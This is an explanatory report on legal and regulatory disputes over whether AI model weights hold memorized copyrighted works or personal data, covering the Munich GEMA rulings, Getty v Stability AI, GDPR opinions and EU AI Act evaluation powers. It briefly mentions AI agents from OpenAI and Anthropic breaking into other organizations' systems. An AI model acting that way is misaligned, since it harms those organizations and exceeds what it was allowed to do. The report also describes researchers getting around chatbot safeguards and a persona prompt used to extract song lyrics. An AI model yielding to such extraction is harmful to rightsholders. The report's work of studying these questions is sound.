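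There is some evidence that models can forget. The Hubble models lost passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but the forgetting took the remaining three-quarters of the run, and those models were small.

A regulator could ask a developer that claims to have removed a book to do the following:

1. Compute the generation probabilities of the book's passages before and after the change, with both short and long prompts.
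2. Compare the new scores with matched controls. They should fall to about the same level. Scores far below it would suggest that the developer had suppressed the passages, since a model that had never seen the book wouldn't find its sentences unusually unlikely.
3. Fine-tune the model briefly on other authors' books and test it again. If the passages come back, the model still contained them.
4. Repeat the usual tests of ability, to find out what else the model has lost.

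Researchers could run a stricter test on Hubble's paired models. In each pair, only one model was trained on the inserted passages. Researchers could apply unlearning to that model and check whether it then behaves like the other. If it does, that would refute the claim that unlearning can't work, but only for small models.

A developer could also prepare for removals by splitting its training data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. Removing a work that appeared in only one part would then mean retraining just one model. But each model would learn from only 1% of the data, so the whole system would probably be much worse.

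A developer therefore has good reason to say that it can't guarantee to remove a work from a large finished model without retraining. That doesn't excuse the developer from blocking the work in its product's outputs or leaving the work out of the next model. A law that requires "removal" should specify which of these it means.

### How the UK government handled evidence on cost

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment published in March alongside its report, compares four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licenses for all training, a broad exception to copyright, and an exception that owners can opt out of. It doesn't put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any of them. The government said the evidence was changing too quickly, and it put off reform.

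The assessment quotes OpenAI's "impossible" sentence as evidence that AI companies acknowledge using unlicensed material. But OpenAI wrote "copyrighted", not "unlicensed", and listed licensed data among its sources. The government also attributed the sentence to "AI developers", although it came from one company.

The same passage cites a musicians' organization's survey in which 99% of creators said someone had scraped their work without consent. Elsewhere, the assessment cites a survey by a body that manages artists' rights, in which 22% had identified their work as used in training and 63% were unsure. The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, but the second result is easier to believe as a measure of what creators know, since few of them can see any training data.

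Many of the figures about the burden on developers also come from interested parties.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 83% of 500 people in the UK AI sector thought a transparency rule would probably delay services | A survey for the CCIA, a technology trade body | It is a prediction, by people the rule could affect |
| Nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches | ACT, a trade body for small technology firms | Nobody knows how many of the delays were due to copyright |
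| 39% of firms that already mine text and data called legal risk a barrier to using more AI | Research that Microsoft commissioned | It covers all legal risks, not only copyright |

The government pointed out the CCIA's interest and the uncertainty about ACT's figure. It also cited an official statistic that about 1% of all UK businesses said legal risks related to copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. Microsoft's 39% figure covers only the 19% of firms that mine text and data, so it represents about 7% of all the firms surveyed. Most of the remaining difference may be because the Microsoft figure counts every kind of legal risk.

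The assessment gives little or no evidence on other points. It says that disclosing every copyrighted work used in training "may be unfeasible", but cites no source and doesn't distinguish between listing web addresses and identifying copyright owners. It also warns that strict rules could lead developers to withdraw their models from Britain. It acknowledges that this hadn't happened in response to the EU's transparency rules, although Meta had canceled the European release of a Llama model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

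The nearest thing to an estimate of data costs is a comparison of two global totals. Sellers of AI training data earned £2.2 billion, about 1% of the £197 billion that went into AI investment in 2024. The government took this as a sign that data isn't the main cost of AI. That may be true today, but developers get much of their data without paying, so the figure is of little use for estimating what they would spend if they had to license everything.

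A reported deal between HarperCollins and Microsoft gives a rough idea of the price of books. It pays authors $2,500 for each book used in training. At that price, a collection the size of Books3 would cost:

196,640 books × $2,500 ≈ $492 million

This leaves out any payment to publishers, the cost of negotiating, authors who refuse or want more, and all works other than books. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote training data even low wages would cost billions of dollars. The largest developers could probably afford such sums, but a startup couldn't.

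The government didn't estimate what licensing would cost compared with developers' revenue in Britain, what it would cost to list sources or check the lists, or how many owners would opt out. The large numbers in the assessment measure other things, such as the £55 billion to £140 billion that it estimates AI adoption could add to the British economy in 2030. A lobbyist who quoted that figure as the cost of a licensing rule would be assuming that the rule would stop AI adoption completely.

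## How regulators and courts have decided whether models contain their training data

Several public bodies have had to consider whether a model's weights contain copyrighted works or personal data. None seems to have run its own test on a model. They relied on published research, outputs collected by one party, points nobody disputed, or general accounts of how language models work. These differences in evidence explain much of the difference between their answers.

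| Body | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg data protection authority, July 2024 | A general account of how language models work | Language models store no personal data |
| European Data Protection Board, December 2024 | Legal analysis and published research | It depends on the model, and the developer has to show that extraction is very unlikely |
| U.S. Copyright Office, May 2025 | Public filings and published research | Weights can be copies of works the model has memorized |
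| High Court in London, November 2025 | Trial evidence, in a case where the claimant didn't argue that the model contained copies | The model never contained the claimant's photographs |
| Regional court in Munich, November 2025 | Chatbot outputs that the claimant's lawyers collected | The models contained nine song lyrics |
| UK government, March 2026 | 11,520 consultation responses and an economic assessment | No decision |

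### The US Copyright Office's conditional answer

Developers told the Copyright Office that their models held no copies, and publishers replied with examples of reproduced text. The Office compared both positions with published research. It reasoned that if a model can produce a near-copy of a training item without the prompt supplying the wording or image, the item must exist in some form in the model's weights.

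Under US law, a copy has to be "fixed", and people must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from it, if necessary with a machine. The U.S. Copyright Office argued that weights meet both conditions for memorized works, because the weights don't change unless someone trains the model further, and software can reproduce the works from them. It therefore saw a "strong argument" that copying such weights also copies the memorized works.

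This could affect companies that had no part in training the model. Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, reported more than six million downloads in a month for one version of Llama 3. If that version has memorized a novel, each download could be another copy of the novel, though the downloader might have a defense such as fair use.

The Office gave a rule for deciding cases. It didn't determine whether Google's "no copy" statement was true of Google's own models, and couldn't have done so from the public record alone.

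The Office also discussed two rulings that seem to conflict. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a federal judge in California called the claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing works "nonsensical". In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another judge allowed a similar claim about Stable Diffusion to proceed. The Office attributed the difference to what the plaintiffs had alleged. The authors suing Meta hadn't alleged that Llama could reproduce their books, whereas the artists in *Andersen* had alleged that their works remained inside the model.

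Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a legal claim. Neither judge made a finding about what the weights contained, so a developer can't cite the word "nonsensical" as evidence that models hold no copies.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI denied that its systems held the lyrics in any fixed form, and argued that the users who typed the prompts had made any copies that appeared in the outputs.

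The two sides disagreed less about the technology than the US filings suggest. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), lists as undisputed that the lyrics were in the training data, that the models produced text partly matching their training data at least in some cases, and that researchers could detect memorized text from token probabilities even without seeing the training data.

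GEMA's lawyers produced the main evidence. They asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", then asked for the chorus or individual verses. For GPT-4o, they set up custom versions of the chatbot, switched off web search and told each version that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics. None of these prompts or settings contained the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI*, the outputs weren't perfect copies, but the court compared them with the originals and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

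On November 11, 2025, the court in GEMA's case against OpenAI ruled that OpenAI's models contained the song lyrics and that this was reproduction under German copyright law. It didn't require GEMA to find a separate record of each song in the weights, so, at least in this court, a model can hold copies without storing them as separate files. OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining. The court rejected this defense, saying the exception covers copies made while preparing a training dataset but not copies left in the model.

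The test was crude compared with the ones researchers use, but it was good enough to show that the models had memorized substantial parts of the songs. The lawyers supplied only titles and instructions, and web search was off. They could have strengthened the test by also asking for the lyrics of songs too new for the models to have seen. Token probabilities also came up in the case. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities for memorized text were "often close to 100%". Such figures need a matched control too, because a model can easily predict a chorus that has already appeared in its output.

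The evidence is weaker on how much of each song the models had memorized. According to PwC, the court described memorization as the complete incorporation of training data into the weights. But an altered or partial output directly shows only that the matching parts are in the weights. OpenAI argued that the fragments of "36 Grad" and "Männer" were not necessarily long enough for copyright to protect. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik (2025) criticizes the court for inferring from short fragments that the model contained a copy.

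This is a fair objection to claiming that a model contains a whole song based on a few lines. It is a weaker objection to the court's order, which bans reproducing the lyrics "in whole or in part", because a model can contain part of a lyric without the rest. Whether that part is long enough to qualify for protection is a legal question.

The ruling also provides little evidence about obscure songs or newer models. The songs in the case were well known, and the court cited repetition across many websites as one reason a model may reproduce a text. By the time of the ruling, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from its German chatbot and introduced GPT-5.

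The ruling is under appeal, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, written after a second GEMA victory in July 2026. The judgment's entry in the Bavarian court database lists the case at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges also referred to C-250/25, a Hungarian case before the European Union's highest court that could clarify the law. In that case, an adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable for responses from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Even if the court agrees, liability for a response wouldn't establish what the model's weights contain, since a chatbot can copy an article it has just found online.

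### GEMA v Suno and the choice of examples

GEMA's second victory, over the music generator Suno, involved a harder test. The judgment, LG München I (2026), says that Suno's training data included all six songs in the case. GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with each song's original lyrics, title and style, but didn't describe its melody, harmony or rhythm. They then compared Suno's music to the original. The lyrics in the output proved nothing, because the prompt had supplied them, so the case depended on the music.

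GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". Each prompt produced two recordings. GEMA said it chose the one that showed the infringement most strikingly.

Choosing the best of many recordings can make a chance resemblance look like memorization. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one recording in 100 would by chance sound enough like the original to persuade a judge. The chance of getting at least one such recording would be:

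- 1 − 0.99³⁵² ≈ 97% for "Atemlos durch die Nacht"
- 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8% for "Mambo No. 5"

If the true figure were one in a million, the selection would hardly matter for either song. GEMA also said that its other attempts produced infringing music, which would make chance a poor explanation. One could test whether chance explains the matches by running the same number of prompts with the lyrics of songs that Suno can't have trained on, and comparing the best match for each.

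On July 31, 2026, a Munich court ruled in the GEMA case that Suno's model had memorized the works and that this was reproduction. The judges compared the music themselves, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' copyright claim over Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Stability AI's training dataset included some of the photographs Getty licenses. But Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it admitted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*).

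Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned importing Stable Diffusion into the UK. British law restricts the import and distribution of an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this definition. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* explains that Getty didn't argue that the model was or included a copy of its photographs. Getty argued that the law didn't require it to be or include one.

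In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge rejected Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy, ruling that something must be a copy to be an infringing copy. The judge found, on the evidence, that the model's weights never contained or stored infringing copies of Getty's works (Adde, 2026).

A developer can't cite the London ruling as proof that image models contain no training images. The trial didn't properly test the court's finding, because Getty had not argued the opposite. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* observes that Getty seems not to have shown that the model produced nearly identical images. The finding also covers only Getty's works. Stable Diffusion had already reproduced the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, an example the US Copyright Office cited six months before the ruling.

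### Why Munich and London reached opposite results

Most of the difference comes from the evidence and from what the claimants chose to argue. GEMA showed the Munich court outputs that closely resembled the lyrics and argued that the models contained the lyrics. Without those outputs, it would have had little basis for that claim. Getty made no such argument about its photographs.

The works also differed in how often they were likely to appear in training data. Lyrics of famous songs are on many websites, often with almost identical wording, so a training set may include them many times. It may include a stock photograph only once or twice. It is therefore plausible that both courts were right about the works they considered, although nobody has published a comparison of those lyrics and photographs.

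The courts also faced different legal questions. The Munich court had to decide whether lyrics memorized in the weights of models running partly on servers in Germany were reproductions. The London court had to decide whether a model with no copies in it could still be an "infringing copy". The London ruling doesn't directly contradict the Munich one, because a claimant could still win under it if a model did contain the claimant's works. But another British judge could disagree with the Munich court about whether weights that can reproduce a work count as a copy.

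The appeals may not settle this. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports that the judge, in granting Getty permission to appeal, said the case raised "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins on its reading of the statute, the model could be an infringing copy without containing any photographs. If Getty loses, the finding about its photographs will stand without further testing.

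### Personal data in weights

Data protection authorities also have to decide whether models contain personal data, such as names and addresses. If a model does, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the model itself. People might then be able to demand that a company correct or delete information in the model's weights.

In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and records relationships between them, and that neither the tokens nor the relationships identify a particular person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. A company could also lawfully use a model whose developer had broken the law in training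 it, as long as its own use followed the rules.

The paper analysed the law and the technology, and the authority didn't test a model for it. Its argument about tokens has the same flaw as OpenAI's description of weights as "large strings of numbers". A medical record can identify a patient even though no single letter in it does. In the Hubble experiment, a model could sometimes pick out the right username from a description of a person's traits, so training can leave a link between a person and facts about them.

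Hamburg's better argument was that an attack to extract personal data from a model could take disproportionate effort. This matters because under the GDPR, whether information counts as personal depends partly on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The paper acknowledged research on such attacks, but argued that a matching output didn't prove that the model had stored the information. Both points can be true of a particular model, but they don't support a conclusion about all language models, because someone has to measure the effort for each one.

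The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took that case-by-case approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It said authorities can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and very unlikely that queries would reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

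The Board expects developers to document this. An authority can examine how the developer selected and filtered its data, what it did during training to limit memorization, and how the model held up against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it regurgitate training data. If the documents don't show that the measures work, the authority may conclude that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

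This puts the burden on the opposite side from the Munich case. GEMA had to show that particular lyrics were in the models, and a few matching outputs were enough. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to show that extraction is very unlikely for everyone in the training data, which is a much harder thing to establish. The Board set no numerical threshold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen people from its training data and extracts nothing about any of them. By the 3 ÷ n rule, up to about 0.3% of the people could still be exposed:

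0.003 × 100 million people = 300,000 people

An authority would have to decide whether that is "very unlikely". It would also need a different test from the one researchers use for books. A 50-token test would miss a phone number, which is far shorter, but a shorter test could mistake correct predictions for memorization, because a model can predict a common first name or an area code without having memorized anything. A fair test would compare real phone numbers with invented ones in the same format.

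The Board rejected Hamburg's general conclusion without adopting the opposite one. Some models may still qualify as anonymous, provided the developer has the evidence.

### The UK government's deferral

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, drew 11,520 responses but produced little evidence about what models contain. Most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. Template letters can show how many people care about a rule, but repeating a claim about model weights adds no evidence that it is true.

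In March 2026, the UK government dropped its preference for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of. It said it wouldn't reform the law until it was confident the changes would meet its aims. It proposed to gather more evidence and watch the lawsuits and the licensing market.

This was reasonable given how little evidence the government had on costs, but it may not help with memorization. The gaps the government describes in its overview are mostly economic: how copyright affects investment, the use of AI and the market for licenses. In its general description of the technology, it says that models translate works into "statistical representations of the world". That is true, but it leaves open whether any of those representations are specific enough to reproduce a book. To find out, the government will have to ask developers for measurements as well as opinions.

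Waiting for the courts has a similar limitation, because judges decide only the claims that the parties bring. In the leading British case, Getty didn't claim that the model contained its photographs.

### Should the answer depend on how easy extraction is?

US courts haven't yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of works it has memorized, according to Lemley and Cooper. They find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, because copyright law has never had to deal with stored information that might or might not reproduce a work when someone uses it. They predict courts will look at what the model can do in practice and find that it contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

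Some limit of this kind makes sense because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including novels that nobody has written. If any chance of producing a book made the model a copy of it, every model would be a copy of practically every book. Requiring extraction to be straightforward avoids that absurd result. It also fits the legal definition of a copy, under which people must be able to perceive or reproduce the work with the help of a machine.

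The prediction is consistent with the Munich ruling. The court emphasized that GEMA's lawyers got the lyrics with simple prompts. It also said that responsibility for an output could shift to a user who deliberately provoked it. The European Data Protection Board's related approach considers the means people are reasonably likely to use, but it is stricter for developers because those means can include deliberate attacks.

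Matched controls could also solve the problem of novels that nobody has written. A court using them could find that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, the court might find a copy of only the much smaller part that someone could extract word for word in 100,000 attempts, or no copy at all if extraction that takes so many attempts isn't "straightforward".

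The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how a court interpreted "straightforward". A court would probably say that Gemini 2.5 Pro made it straightforward to extract much of *Harry Potter*, since the model complied with the first request. OpenAI would have a good argument that extracting *A Game of Thrones* was not straightforward, since the authors' expert needed millions of prompts to get one long excerpt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to classify, because it produced almost all of *Harry Potter* but refused at first.

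A model could also come to count as a copy of a novel without any change to its weights, if a researcher published an easier way to extract the text. A company that had bought the model in good faith could not predict this. Courts could limit the test to methods known when the company acquired the model, but then the same file might be a copy for a later customer but not an earlier one.

Filters cause a related problem if they determine whether a model's weights are a copy, because a developer can then change the weights' legal status without removing anything from them. Filters can still protect publishers from copied lyrics appearing in a chatbot. In one lawsuit, Anthropic agreed to a court order requiring it to maintain safeguards against outputs that infringe music publishers' copyrights, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes.

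Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Lemley has worked for developers, which is a reason to read the argument carefully, but he had no clients as of July 2026. The article also presents the test as a prediction about courts, not as the best rule.

A legislature that used ease of extraction as its test could avoid some of these problems by applying it to the weights without filters when a developer distributes them, and to the complete service when customers can only use the model through it. The law would also have to specify how much of the original text the tester may include in the prompt, how many attempts are allowed, and how much text the model must reproduce. Otherwise, experts for the two sides could run sound tests on the same model and still disagree about whether it contains a copy.

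## Procedures for getting evidence and settling technical disputes

A regulator can ask a developer for better evidence at almost no cost. Legal orders, tests and expert panels are slower and more expensive, so they make most sense when the developer has not given a usable answer to a well-framed question.

### Asking better questions

Submissions to the Copyright Office's inquiry mixed facts with opinions. A consultation could include a one-page form where developers, rightsholders and academics state their technical claims separately from their legal arguments. The answers below are invented.

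| Question | An answer nobody can check | An answer somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Our models don't store books | Given 50 tokens of a book, the model outputs the next 50 for fewer than 1 in 1,000 passages |
| Which model? | Our models | Version 7, released in March 2026, with output filters off |
| How did you measure it? | Internal testing | 100,000 random passages from the books in the training data, always picking the most likely token |
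| What is the source? | It is well known | The attached report and code |
| Who could check it? | Nobody outside the company | The agency's expert, on our machines |
| Who paid for the evidence? | (blank) | We did |

Nobody has to answer a consultation, so some submitters will leave parts of the form blank. The agency can announce in advance that it will give unsourced technical claims no weight, and then list those claims in its final report. It should ask for less evidence from people who can't run measurements. For example, an illustrator who has seen an image generator copy a drawing could give only the prompt, the date and the output.

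The Copyright Office's round of replies would have been more useful if the Office had first restated each technical claim in a testable form and asked the filer to confirm, correct or withdraw it. For example, the Office could have asked Google whether it meant that nobody can recover 50 tokens of training text from any of its models. Google could then have defended or narrowed that claim.

Even judges can struggle to get precise answers. In October 2026, the judge in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic complained that she couldn't get them about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

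### The EU's power to demand answers and test models

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act (available on the European Commission's website), the Commission can demand a general-purpose model developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. It has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. The documentation has to describe the training data, including where it came from.

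Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that refusing to answer is punishable on its own. A developer risks much less by saying in a consultation that its models hold no copies.

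The European Commission's *Article 92* gives its AI Office a second power, which is to evaluate the model itself. The office can do this to check compliance when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and this can extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. With that access, an evaluator could run almost any memorization test. The regulation doesn't specifically mention training data, so a search of the data would probably have to rely on Article 91 or on the wording about employees' access.

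The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging during an evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could see the passages used in a memorization test and add them to its filter.

The Commission can use these powers to investigate memorization only in connection with a duty in the Act, such as the duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting opt-outs. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright, and that promise is probably the easiest basis for a memorization test.

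The Commission has used the first power but, as of late November 2026, doesn't seem to have announced any use of the second. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details. The questions that have become public are mostly about security, not copyright.

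An open letter to the European Council urges EU leaders to make sure that enforcement moves on to evaluations and that the EU develops the capacity to verify developers' claims (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

### Other ways to compel evidence

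Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 to ask seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC could use a similar order to ask developers for any memorization rates they have already measured. It is less clear that it could make them run new tests. The FTC generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it sends the same questions to ten or more companies.

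The Copyright Office has no comparable power for its policy studies. It would have to persuade the FTC to ask, or a congressional committee to issue a subpoena.

European data protection authorities can demand information, carry out audits, and access personal data and the equipment that processes it. They have investigated AI companies, and Italy's authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. But authorities have lacked standard tools for testing models. In June 2025, the French authority, CNIL, and three partners announced PANAME, an 18-month project to build software for testing whether a model reveals personal data. If companies and authorities used the same software, they could spend less time arguing about methods. Copyright owners would benefit only indirectly, because these powers cover personal data and most of a novel isn't personal data.

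Litigants in US courts have gained more access to training data than regulators appear to have. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors suing it inspect its training data in a secure room at its offices, on a computer with no internet connection. It gave The New York Times access through virtual machines. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data before OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their search results.

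Outsiders usually learn little from such inspections, because court orders keep most of the results confidential. A regulator may see only the figures that each side puts in its public briefs, and each side has an interest in choosing figures that support its case.

### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

Developers often object that answering a regulator's questions would reveal trade secrets. xAI, now SpaceXAI, is making that argument in court against California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data.

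xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and fail to make clear what it required. The next day, it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that wasn't enough to block the law.

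The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and hadn't ruled by November 28. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal is only about temporary relief, but legal experts told Transformer, for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a ruling could threaten disclosure laws across the country. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports California's law and argues that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems.

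xAI has a reasonable point about detailed public disclosure. A rival could learn something from an exact list of sources and how much the company used of each. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, which makes it harder to argue that any summary would give away secrets. Sokhansanj adds that laws can reduce the problem by sending information to regulators instead of the public, or by allowing companies to redact secrets, as another California law, SB 53, does.

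A memorization rate should be easier to demand than a list of sources, because rivals can learn little from it about where the data came from. A regulator could also publish the rate while keeping the data behind it confidential.

Confidentiality creates a problem if a regulator accuses someone based on documents that the accused can't read. The EU's rules for AI Act cases deal with this by letting named outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, but they can't show it to the company that hired them. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can withhold documents even from them.

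### Who runs the tests

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test commercial models, often under voluntary agreements with developers. They mostly work on security risks, such as hacking, so testing whether a model has memorized books would be new to them. But they have the technical staff that a copyright office usually lacks.

Getting access to a model can take longer than testing it. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September 2026, three months late (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). A developer may also replace a model before a slow evaluation ends, so a regulator should ask the developer to preserve the version under test.

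For many memorization tests, nobody outside the company needs a copy of the weights. The tester can send passages to a computer at the company, which runs the model without filters and returns only the generation probabilities. The tester must be sure that the company is running the right model, so the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of the weights in advance, and an inspector could check that the file on the machine matches it. Keeping the weights at the company also protects it from a leak by the regulator.

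Universities could do some of the testing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from very large online platforms. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts but doesn't give researchers a comparable right to apply for access to a model. A legislature could create that right, with an independent body to approve the researchers and their security arrangements.

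Researchers who test a model without the company's permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, but Ahmed and colleagues had to do this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. In 2024, hundreds of people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules.

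The Copyright Office considered a related request the same year. Researchers wanted an exemption from the US ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works so they could study bias and other problems in generative AI. The Office recommended against it, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption would not change.

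A useful safe harbor would cover account closures as well as lawsuits. It could require researchers to keep their query logs, respect users' privacy and avoid publishing whole books. The company shouldn't be able to veto the results, because it could then approve only the researchers it expected to be friendly.

### Who judges the results

The AI Act has a scientific panel of independent experts, whose main job is to warn the AI Office about risks from general-purpose models. The panel can ask the Commission to require documents from a developer, according to the European Commission's *Recital 163*. The AI Office first decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, according to a copy of the rules on SpringLex (2025). Only the panel member leading the work and named contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time (SpringLex,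 *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*, 2025). These limits protect companies, but they also mean that most of the panel has to rely on a few colleagues' reading of the evidence.

US federal courts use Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide which experts a jury may hear. Whoever offers an expert has to show that the testimony is probably based on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges can also consider whether the method has been tested, has a known error rate and is accepted by other experts.

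Memorization tests with matched controls should do well under Rule 702, because the tester chooses the false-positive rate in advance. Outsiders can't establish that rate for membership inference on ordinary text, so it should do badly. An expert who cites the finding that models reproduced 85% to 90% of some books should expect questions about five-word matches and the lack of a test on new novels. Rule 702 doesn't bind an agency running a consultation, but the agency could ask the same questions.

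Federal judges can also appoint their own experts under Rule 706, though they rarely do. In a survey published in 1993, only about one in five had ever done so. In 1996, the judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. About two years later, they reported that the evidence didn't support a link between the implants and the diseases the lawsuits blamed on them. That would be a long wait in a dispute about a language model, but a court-appointed expert could work much faster there because memorization tests can take days.

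Both sides can also agree on the test before anyone knows the result. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. They reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and in 2023 reported that the plateau was real but mostly limited to the unhappiest people.

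An agreed protocol might have prevented much of the dispute over fine-tuned models. The lead researcher sent Cooper a draft in March 2026, before publication. Cooper raised some of the most serious objections privately but thought the exchange went badly and withheld the rest until September, months after the paper came out. If the two had agreed beforehand on the minimum match length and on a set of new novels as controls, they could have argued about the results instead of the method.

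Either side can undermine an agreed protocol by refusing every serious test or insisting on one too weak to find anything. A regulator should therefore set a deadline, after which it chooses the protocol itself and publishes each side's objections.

### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that the US government create an institution to judge scientific disputes separately from political ones. By 1976, a presidential advisory group had worked out a plan for this institution, known as the science court. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other side would accept or challenge them. Advocates would then cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields, who would rule on the facts but make no policy recommendations.

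The government never set up the court. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor proposed one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms. The closest real example may be the panel of three scientists that the US Food and Drug Administration convened on the sweetener aspartame. In 1980, the panel rejected the claim that aspartame damages the brain but advised against approval until there was more research on tumors. The agency's new commissioner disagreed and approved aspartame the next year.

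Critics said that facts and values are too hard to separate, and that a courtroom format encourages people to exaggerate their disagreements. Memorization suits this format better than most subjects do, because whether a model can produce a particular page is a factual question. But scientists have no special authority on the legal question of whether the result counts as a copy.

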